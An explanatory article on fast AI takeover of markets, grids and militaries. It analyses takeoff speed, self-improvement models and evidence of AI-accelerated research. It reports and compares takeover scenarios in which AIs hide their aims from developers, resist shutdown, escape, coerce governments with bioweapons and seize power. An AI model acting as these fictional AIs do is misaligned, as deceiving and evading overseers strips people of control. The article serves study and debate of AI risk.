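# Fast AI takeover of financial markets, power grids and military systems

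## What is a fast AI takeover?

A fast AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system gains, within days or weeks, power over human affairs that people cannot take back. In the usual telling, the system first improves itself until it is far more capable than any human. It then uses that capability to take control of the things a modern state runs on, such as its financial markets, power grids and armed forces. The idea is part of a debate that has run since the 1960s, and much of its vocabulary comes from the statistician I. J. Good, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

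### The rise in capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task, though definitions vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, uses the word both for a system that outdoes the brightest human minds in every field and for one that outdoes all of humanity's intelligence combined. The difference matters because anyone who tries to seize a country's institutions faces many people working together, and a system that could beat any single expert might still lose to a million of them.

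I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives a reason why machines might get from the lower bar to the higher one quickly. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine "could design even better machines", those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good thought this would "unquestionably" happen, though Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) notes that many people have since questioned that word.

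Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the loop, uses the term broadly to include systems that improve their own files, systems that build an entirely new successor, and cases in which people still do almost all of the work. By that standard, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them.

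The loop would become explosive if the machine supplied a large enough share of each step. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, illustrates the idea with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its staff spend about half a percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a gain to notice. If Google's products were doing most of its engineers' work, nearly the whole 10% would go into the next round.

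Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Hard Takeoff* compares an AI improving itself to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A $100 bond at 10% pays out $300 over thirty years if the owner spends the interest each year. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the holding grows to about $1,745. The comparison shows why self-improvement would progress differently from steady outside effort, but it assumes a constant rate of return. If each improvement made the next one much harder to find, the process would stall, an outcome Yudkowsky later called the "intelligence fizzle".

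A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or a few months. This range is deliberately wide because the sources that shaped the term differ on the duration. Good's passage on the intelligence explosion gives none. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), wrote that a fast takeoff occurs over "some short temporal interval, such as minutes, hours ...". Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that "self-improvement reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes both statements and sets the limit at a couple of weeks. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, extends a fast or "hard" takeoff to months.

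Some of the disagreement is only about labels. Bostrom's next category, the moderate takeoff, lasts months or years, so a takeoff of three weeks fits neither his fast nor his moderate category. Some of it is about when to start measuring. Bostrom starts at human-level AI. Yudkowsky starts at "criticality", a term from nuclear physics for the point at which a reaction sustains itself, and a system might spend a long time at or near human level before reaching it. The difference in duration also matters in practice, because a government can call in experts, pass an emergency law and order companies to switch machines off in two months, but can do almost none of that in an afternoon.

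### The gain in power

An AI takeover is a gain in an AI system's power that people cannot reverse. It should be kept distinct from takeoff, which is a rise in what an AI system can do, because either could happen without the other. LessWrong's definition of takeoff includes both, since it has takeoff end with a system "capable enough to control the fate of civilization".

Good, the first writer on an intelligence explosion, did not treat it as a disaster. His abstract opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A present-day version of takeoff without takeover is what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to improve explosively and its operators to stay in charge throughout. The operators would then hold what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to achieve complete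 world domination. That might be a calamity for the rest of the world, but a government or a company would hold the power, with the AI as its instrument.

Takeoff could also fail to give anyone a decisive lead, a possibility on which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. The economist Robin Hanson considered software copies of human brains that run twenty times faster than the originals. If every team could run such copies equally cheaply, the whole economy would speed up and no team would pull away from the others. Hanson accepted that world growth could become very fast, and thought it possible but not very likely that one machine would go from knowing hardly anything to taking over the world in a couple of weeks. Yudkowsky expected the first working prototype to have a large advantage from the start. He also pointed out that even a widely shared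 takeoff would leave behind everyone with a biological brain. This second point does not refute Hanson's doubt that a single system would suddenly seize control, but it does show that people could gradually lose their influence without such a seizure.

The reverse case, takeover without takeoff, takes several forms, one of which is gradual. In what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligent AI. One route to this outcome is that people cede control bit by bit as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles, so there may be no single day on which the takeover happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

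Another form of takeover does not require general intelligence. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6* suggested that an AI could take over if it were very good in one area critical to civilisation, such as warfare or trading, and could outwit the people trying to stop it. The reader's example was a trading system that arranged its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions. Luuk similarly argues that an agent with little intelligence or understanding can have very large effects if people have given it decisive access.

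Takeoff and takeover can also happen at different speeds. In the comments under *hard takeoff*, one reader took the term to mean an explosion without warning, and argued that if the explosion could not start until an AI was smart enough to rewrite an AI textbook, people might have years or decades of warning. Another replied that even a six-month takeoff would probably leave people unable to react, because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready and then move suddenly. Neither reader offered evidence, but the exchange illustrates the distinction. A slow takeoff could end in a sudden takeover, while an AI that took off quickly could still spend years without power over anything outside its own data centre.

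### Human command and three ways to lose it

When an AI takes over a market, a grid or an army, people lose command of it. Human command is the ability of authorised people to see what a system is doing, give it orders that it follows, and stop it. A grid run by a criminal gang is also out of human command, because the gang is not authorised to run it.

In writing about AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Human command, as the term is used here, is command of the market, grid or army that the AI might reach, so an AI could escape its developers' control and still have no hold on the electricity supply. Luuk, for a different purpose, defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access. People can give a machine this kind of control without losing command.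 An airliner's autopilot has a good deal of it, but the pilots keep full command of the aircraft because they can watch what the autopilot does, give it a new course and switch it off.

Command can fail in three degrees, and an ordinary email account is enough to show them.

- Disruption: the system fails. The email provider has an outage, and for an afternoon nobody can send or read anything.
- Lockout: the system runs, but its operators cannot direct it. The account goes on receiving messages and sending its automatic holiday reply, while the owner's password no longer works.
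- Capture: the system obeys somebody else, in this case the AI. A stranger is logged in and writing to the owner's bank and family, who believe the messages and act on them.

Blackouts and market crashes are disruptions, which an AI could cause without capturing the grid or the market. Controlling a grid means being able to keep the power on in one place and withhold it in another, day after day, against the wishes of the people who run it. Causing a blackout requires much less. During a blackout nobody controls the grid, and the engineers whose job is to restart it still have the authority to do so. In a crash people may lose their savings within minutes, but the exchange can still suspend trading and the courts can still decide who owns what. Much public discussion of AI mistakes such disruption for capture, for example by taking a blackout as proof that a machine controls the grid. An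 AI seeking lasting power might also have little use for a dead grid, since its own computers need electricity.

Disruption could still be catastrophic. Chin counts as catastrophic any risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the social and political order. A long enough blackout across a large enough area could qualify, even if no AI had gained power over anything. Disruption might also serve as a threat or a distraction. But disruption alone is not a takeover, because in a takeover people cannot take the power back.

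The boundaries are not always sharp. For example, switching off the trading system described earlier would do too much damage. Its operators can see what it is doing and have a working switch, so on paper they have command. But they will not use the switch, and if the system also ignores their instructions, their situation is closest to lockout. Operators can gradually lose command in this way even if no device fails.

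### The questions a takeover depends on

The claim that an AI could take markets, grids and armed forces within weeks is several claims joined together, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others. They amount to five questions:

1. Could an AI become capable enough, fast enough?
2. Would that capability turn into control over things in the world, and how quickly?
3. Would the AI try to take power at all?
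4. Could it capture each of the systems in question, as opposed to breaking them or locking people out?
5. Could people prevent the takeover, or reverse it once it had begun?

Much of the disagreement among experts is over which question in this list is the first they would answer no. For adherents of the replacement doctrine, the third view that Amadori and colleagues describe, it is mostly the first question. They expect AI to take over some or most of the tasks that people now do, but not to overturn the existing economic and geopolitical order. Adherents of the dominance doctrine answer yes to the first two questions but expect the builders of a superintelligence to keep control of it. Adherents of the extinction doctrine doubt that anyone will know how to do that in time. Luuk assumes a superintelligence for the sake of argument and scrutinizes the second question, breaking a fast catastrophe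 into six conditions, most of which depend on gaining knowledge or control quickly.

The answers depend on one another. The answer to the first question affects the third, because an AI only slightly ahead of its human opponents might do better to wait. If the answer to the first is no, the gradual routes to takeover would still be open. The fourth question may have a different answer for each system, because markets, grids and armies fail in different ways and different people have the authority to stop them. An AI might capture one, lock people out of another and cause only a temporary breakdown in the third.

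## What do published takeover scenarios describe?

Several writers have described an AI takeover as a sequence of events, from the first dangerous system to the end of human control. Each had to decide how capable the AI is, what it gains first and how long it needs, so readers can compare their accounts with the claim that an AI could take control of markets, power grids and armed forces, all within weeks.

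### Covert preparation, then open action

The best-known early scenario, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, has four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that still depends on them for most of its improvement. In the second, the AI becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself until it is superintelligent. In the third, it hides its aims and cooperates with its developers while it secretly prepares to act. In the fourth, which begins only when people can no longer stop it, the AI acts openly. It might start this phase with a strike that wipes out humanity, using weapons it has already invented and put in place.

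Bostrom credits the AI with "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky's blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* lists them as AI research, hacking, psychological manipulation, making money, planning, and developing weapons that are cheap and quick to build but can overpower human militaries. An AI with all six would have little need to take over an existing army.

Bostrom considered an AI that gains power by manipulating financial markets, hijacking politics or hacking into existing weapons. Such an AI would not need new weapons, but Bostrom suspected that this route would be needlessly slow because it depends on people and institutions that move at human speed. The faster route he described depends on machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules, which did not exist when he wrote.

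Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a more recent story of secret preparation in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable copies itself off its developer's computers, acquires money and human helpers, and causes an epidemic that leaves people dependent on AI. They use the story to illustrate how people might lose, and do not predict that events will follow it.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

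Karnofsky thinks that an AI no cleverer than a person could still defeat humanity, because there could be so many copies of it. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

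Karnofsky asks readers who doubt that software without bodies could be dangerous to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He assumes that "for some weird reason" humans keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. He leaves aside why the AIs would try and considers only whether they could succeed.

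The copies' main weakness is that people could attack or switch off the servers they run on, many of which are in a few places. They would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and factories without interference. They might obtain one through human allies, by deceiving the company that runs them, or by striking a deal with a government. Until then they would mostly behave themselves, because isolated attacks would be bound to fail, and people would go on giving them work. By the time they turned on people, they might already be operating military drones and aircraft. The AIs in the scenario also earn money by trading in financial markets, which works only if the markets keep functioning.

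The calculation gives the size of a workforce but doesn't show how fast that workforce could conquer anything, and Karnofsky sets no timetable. The Effective Altruism Forum post *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* began as an attempt to turn his argument into a story. Its writer found this hard to do without first fleshing out the argument, and tentatively concluded that Karnofsky had left out the likely geopolitics and the messiness of real events.

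### Control handed over

The most detailed scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025). Five authors, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it after about 25 tabletop exercises. The scenario has two endings, and the AI takes over in the one where a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps racing against China.

OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027, and its AI systems then speed up its research so much that it has a superintelligence by December. In the autumn, its researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it because the leading Chinese company is only two months behind. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, equivalent to 18 million researchers at normal speed. This is a small fraction of Karnofsky's 300 million, but each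 copy is better at research than any person. Agent-4 uses these copies to build a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

People then give Agent-5 nearly everything it needs. OpenBrain lets it optimise power plants and data centres, lobby the government and work on defence research. In 2028 it persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, so they put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones in which an AI plans everything, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty that replaces both with a single successor, which serves the AIs' goals. In mid-2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

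Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the new zones, and the Dow Jones index passes one million. Earlier in the story, people worried that AI would cause stock market crashes. When the crashes don't happen, the public becomes more willing to ignore other warnings.

The deception in the story is mostly ordinary. AI Futures Project avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and says the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, the plot depends heavily on the committee's vote and on the race with China, which gives every later official a reason to hand over more control.

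The date of this takeover depends on how takeover is defined. The killing begins about two and a half years after superintelligence arrives. But the scenario describes December 2027, when superintelligence arrives, as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control of their future. If a takeover is a gain in power that people cannot take back, this one is complete within weeks. At that point, the AI has the trust of the people who run a company and a government. The robot factories and most of the military deployment come later, with human consent.

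Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained these choices in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain because the leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, and an escaped copy would have too few to keep up with the systems it left behind. By staying, it can gain control of the company and, through it, the government. It then waits until 2030 to be sure that it can survive without people. But Lifland added that the authors had not thought much about the exact timing and did not feel strongly about it, so the delay is weak evidence of how long an AI would need. He also put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, so he considers the scenario's ending only one of several possibilities.

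### Revisions and variations

The year in the title *AI 2027* was its authors' single most likely year for AGI, though many readers thought they were confident about it. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained that newspapers had compared the old most likely year with new medians, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

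The forecasts have since moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the pace in the story. At 75% of that pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027.

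For a takeover within weeks, the time between milestones matters more than the date of the first one. The August update accounts for the time it takes to train a new model before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In the story, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes nine months. Lifland told AXRP that his median estimate for roughly the same step was two years, with a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledged that, as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI companies' research into a single national effort, as it does in the story from mid-2026. This matters because fear of China persuades the Americans in the story to give the AI so much power.

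*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a variation by a different writer, drops another assumption, that one company is far ahead. In this scenario, three American companies are within a month of one another, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. It escapes with the help of a Chinese AI, then seeks power by offering its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. Two months after Agent-4 became the first superhuman AI researcher, its Chinese ally has great influence over the leadership in Beijing and could probably command substantial military resources, but not enough for a takeover any time soon.

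The AI also escapes in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a story published on LessWrong in 2025. As Lifland recalled it on AXRP, the AI releases a biological weapon for which it already has vaccines, then coerces governments into cooperating by giving the vaccines only to countries that agree to help it.

### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Capability assumed | Time from that capability to takeover | Finance, energy and armed forces | Seized or handed over? |
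|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Superintelligence with "superpowers" | No fixed schedule; the open phase could be sudden | The AI can bypass all three by using new weapons; manipulating markets is a slower alternative | Seized, after a period of deception |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI able to escape and plan in secret | Longer than weeks | The AI acquires money; an epidemic makes people dependent on AI | Seized, with human help |
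| Karnofsky | Hundreds of millions of human-level copies | No schedule | AIs earn money by trading and may already operate military drones; power grids play no part | Partly handed over, then seized |
| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, as Lifland described it to AXRP | An AI able to escape and make a biological weapon | Two years for the whole story, according to its title | Governments help in return for vaccines | Seized by coercion |
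| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence | Weeks until people cannot recover control; about two and a half years until the killing | Markets boom; the AI optimises power plants; commanders deploy it willingly | Handed over under deception |
| Veld | Superhuman AI researcher | Still out of reach after two months | The AI seeks access to infrastructure and military technology through friendly governments | Escape, then largely by invitation |

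None of these scenarios has an AI capture markets, power grids and armed forces within weeks. Bostrom's takeover could end very quickly, but only because new weapons make it unnecessary to capture the old institutions. Among the scenarios that give dates, *AI 2027* has the fastest irreversible loss of control, and its AI relies on people who want what it offers. In the authors' summary, humans "voluntarily give autonomy to seemingly aligned AIs".

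In these scenarios, the money, weapons and factories mostly come from institutions that keep working, and the AI never has much reason to break or seize those institutions early.

The agreement among the scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were not written independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped Veld with his story, and Karnofsky builds on Bostrom. The writers also want readers to believe them, which gives them a reason to choose undramatic steps. Lifland told AXRP that *AI 2027* probably has too few wild events, since a story that picks the most likely outcome each month ends up calmer than real life. This could partly explain why the scenarios don't include a sudden seizure of all three systems.

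Scenarios that end in violence depend heavily on a new weapon working. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) calls the biological attack in *AI 2027* "far from the slam-dunk" that the story makes it, and asks what would happen if the defenders had AI superpowers too. In *AI 2027* the defenders have no such help, because the most capable American and Chinese AIs have already merged against them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would still have a trustworthy AI of similar ability when the attack came.

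### Missing steps and the charge of vagueness

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, object that AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom among them, describe loss of control vaguely and argue for the risk mostly from first principles. They think such work shows that a catastrophe is conceivable but gives no guidance to act on and doesn't explain how an AI with the wrong goals would cause large-scale damage. A reader of such work might reasonably conclude that there is time to wait for clearer signs.

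The objection only partly applies to Karnofsky's post. He devotes an appendix to how the AIs might avoid being switched off. He is less specific about how they would then defeat everyone else. He mentions building military equipment, disabling other people's equipment and inventing new weapons, but does not develop any of these ideas. He also says little about why AIs from rival companies would side with one another against people, though his reply to those who hope for a balance of power depends on it.

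*AI 2027* is much more specific about how the AI gains power, but it also has gaps. The largest is how Agent-4 manages to give its successor the goals it wants, which OpenBrain's researchers had failed to do. The text calls this a difficult technical problem and adds that Agent-4 "is up to the challenge". When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why Agent-4 should succeed where people had failed, Lifland guessed that it could put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem, and suggested that passing on an existing goal might be easier than instilling a new one. These are reasons to think that Agent-4 could succeed, but they don't show that it would do so within a couple of months.

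Writers have answered the charge of vagueness in different ways. Karnofsky presents his details as examples, and maintains that a huge, coordinated population of capable AIs would be dangerous whichever route it took. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a game against a far stronger chess player, in which a spectator can predict who will win but not the moves. AI Futures Project uses a similar comparison, but thought that a story which stopped at "the AI finds a way" would lose much of its value, so it guessed at the moves and invited others to write better ones. The details are individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving the goals the project chose for the AI a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

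The chess comparison is a fair answer to someone who demands the exact moves an AI would make. It is less useful for judging a claim that a takeover would take weeks, because you can know who will win a game without knowing how long it will last. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas an AI would start with almost none of the world's factories, weapons or legal authority.

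## Could an AI improve itself within weeks?

Arguments that an AI could take over within weeks usually start with one that improves itself that quickly. A better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last, and whether an AI could improve itself within weeks depends on how these two effects compare. A simple growth model shows when the extra research outpaces the extra difficulty, and evidence published in November 2026 gives some idea of which is stronger now.

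### The feedback loop

AI companies make progress by using more chips and by improving their software, which includes algorithms, training methods and training data. New chip factories take years to build, so any improvement within weeks would have to come almost entirely from software. An AI that does research might find a way to train or run AI models with less computing power. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, or faster ones, which would find the next improvement sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and speed up AI progress considerably.

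The outcome depends on a number called r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Capability here means how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. If r is 2, doubling total research makes the software four times as capable.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to AI capability. Each time capability doubles, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Doublings arrive at a steady pace if r is exactly 1, and more and more slowly if it is below 1.

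The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Total for all further doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 4, 4, 4, 4 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | About 37 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | About 14 months |
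| Extremely large | 0.5 times | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 8 months |

The last column gives the time by which capability would become infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, and the model must have stopped describing reality by then. The bottom row matches a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, they can then work twice as fast and make the next doubling in one. If this pattern continued, speed would become infinite after four years. The total is never less than twice the first doubling time, so a process whose first doubling takes four months would need at least eight months rather than weeks, however large r is.

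To finish within weeks, the process would have to begin much faster. If full automation made research ten times as fast from the start, the first doubling would take 12 days instead of four months. The whole process would then take about six weeks if r is 2, and a little under four months if r is 1.2.

How fast a takeoff seems also depends on when one starts counting. A million-fold rise in software capability is about twenty doublings. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes four months, the first ten doublings take about 13 months and the last ten take less than two weeks. Someone who thinks AI reaches human level only after the tenth doubling would call this a takeoff of weeks, while someone watching from the beginning would have had more than a year's warning. If r is 1.2, the last ten doublings still take about eight months.

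### What the simple model leaves out

AIs doing research need chips for experiments as well as for running themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. If the stock of chips is fixed, quadrupling labour then only doubles the pace of research. Including this limit in the simple model raises the threshold for accelerating progress to r = 2. At exactly that value, the 14-month explosion would become a steady series of four-month doublings.

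A million copies of one AI researcher may pursue many of the same ideas, so doubling the copies doesn't double the discoveries.

Each round of the loop also takes time, and often includes training a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. With a fixed generation time, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would come in steps, which in many of these loops could last months or even years. If each new model took three months to design and train, six weeks would not be enough for a single round.

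The months it takes to train a new model are a strong reason to doubt a takeoff within weeks, though not a decisive one. An AI could improve itself faster, for instance by fine-tuning its own model or rewriting the software that gives the model its tools. Nobody knows how far these quick improvements could go without a new model. A single training run could also produce a very large rise in capability. The run would take months, but the rise would seem to come all at once when it finished.

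The model also treats r as constant, although improvements must run out eventually. It treats capability as a single quantity, although having more or faster copies of a researcher is not the same as having a cleverer one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes such models as modelling an explosion of labour. By that reasoning, they may set a lower bound on the speed of progress, since an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Companies would probably also keep adding chips, which would speed up progress further.

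### Estimates of r and of the size of an explosion

To measure r, researchers need to know how much a type of software has improved and how much research went into it. They lack good records of either for the leading AI models. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated r for several other types of software, including chess programs, and their results fell on both sides of 1.

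In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 study from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2 for r, with a range from roughly 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range the loop fades, and at the top it comes close to Solomonoff's example. They combined r with estimates of how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, and how much researchers get in each other's way as their numbers grow.

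Davidson and Houlden put the probability that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year at about 60%, and the probability that it would fit in more than ten years of progress at about 20%. These figures cover software improvements alone, so growth in computing power would add further progress.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate such numbers with an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested that a million-fold gain in software might yield a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, would end with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

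Davidson and Houlden called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version thought they should have stressed this much more, since a 40-page analysis with thousands of simulated outcomes can make crude guesses look like measurements. The criticism is fair, because the range for r includes values that give opposite answers to the question the model is meant to settle, and the mathematics can't narrow that range.

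### The evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to a direct measurement. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It reviewed scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on chips and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain it.

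Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

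Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers accelerate.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also thought progress was now several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, though in August the team behind that scenario had judged progress to be behind it.

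Cotra argues that for AI progress to have doubled in pace, researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from chips, whose growth had not sped up, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Software progress in turn depends on both experiments and research labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of the software speed-up, or a factor of four to nine. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because the easier improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models.

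On these figures, a tenfold gain in labour produced a twofold gain in progress. This shows how much the chips and the difficulty of research slow the loop, but also how much of the work AI already does. Cotra stresses the second point, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that, in light of the finding, he now thinks improvements in AI yield much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about whether the extra labour yields progress when chips are limited. The speed-up counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in chips, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. Such a cap would still allow very fast progress, but a company moving at five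 times today's pace would need more than ten weeks to make what is now a year's progress.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific potential bottlenecks. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and researchers described only "signs of life". The simple model, by contrast, starts at the point when AI does all the research.

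Test scores may also overstate how useful AI is in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from tests with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The measure was the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with 80% success. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam's figures come from different companies, so they don't directly contradict METR's, but they do suggest that a model could double its pace on well-defined tasks while messier research sped up much less.

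A sudden jump in progress also doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos improved much faster than the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes the company as saying it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but would not publish the details.

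### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company reaches when AI helps double the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a doubling means two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

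On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. The announcement is therefore a forecast by well-informed people, some of whom also have an interest in attracting investors, and it adds little that outsiders can test.

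METR had already questioned Anthropic's earlier, more cautious position. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from them were low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

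### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Two weeks after the filing, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagreed about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion before 2029 produces AI more competent than any human expert. Patel summarised Erdil's estimate as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. In the conversation, Erdil gave 10–20% for the next three years.

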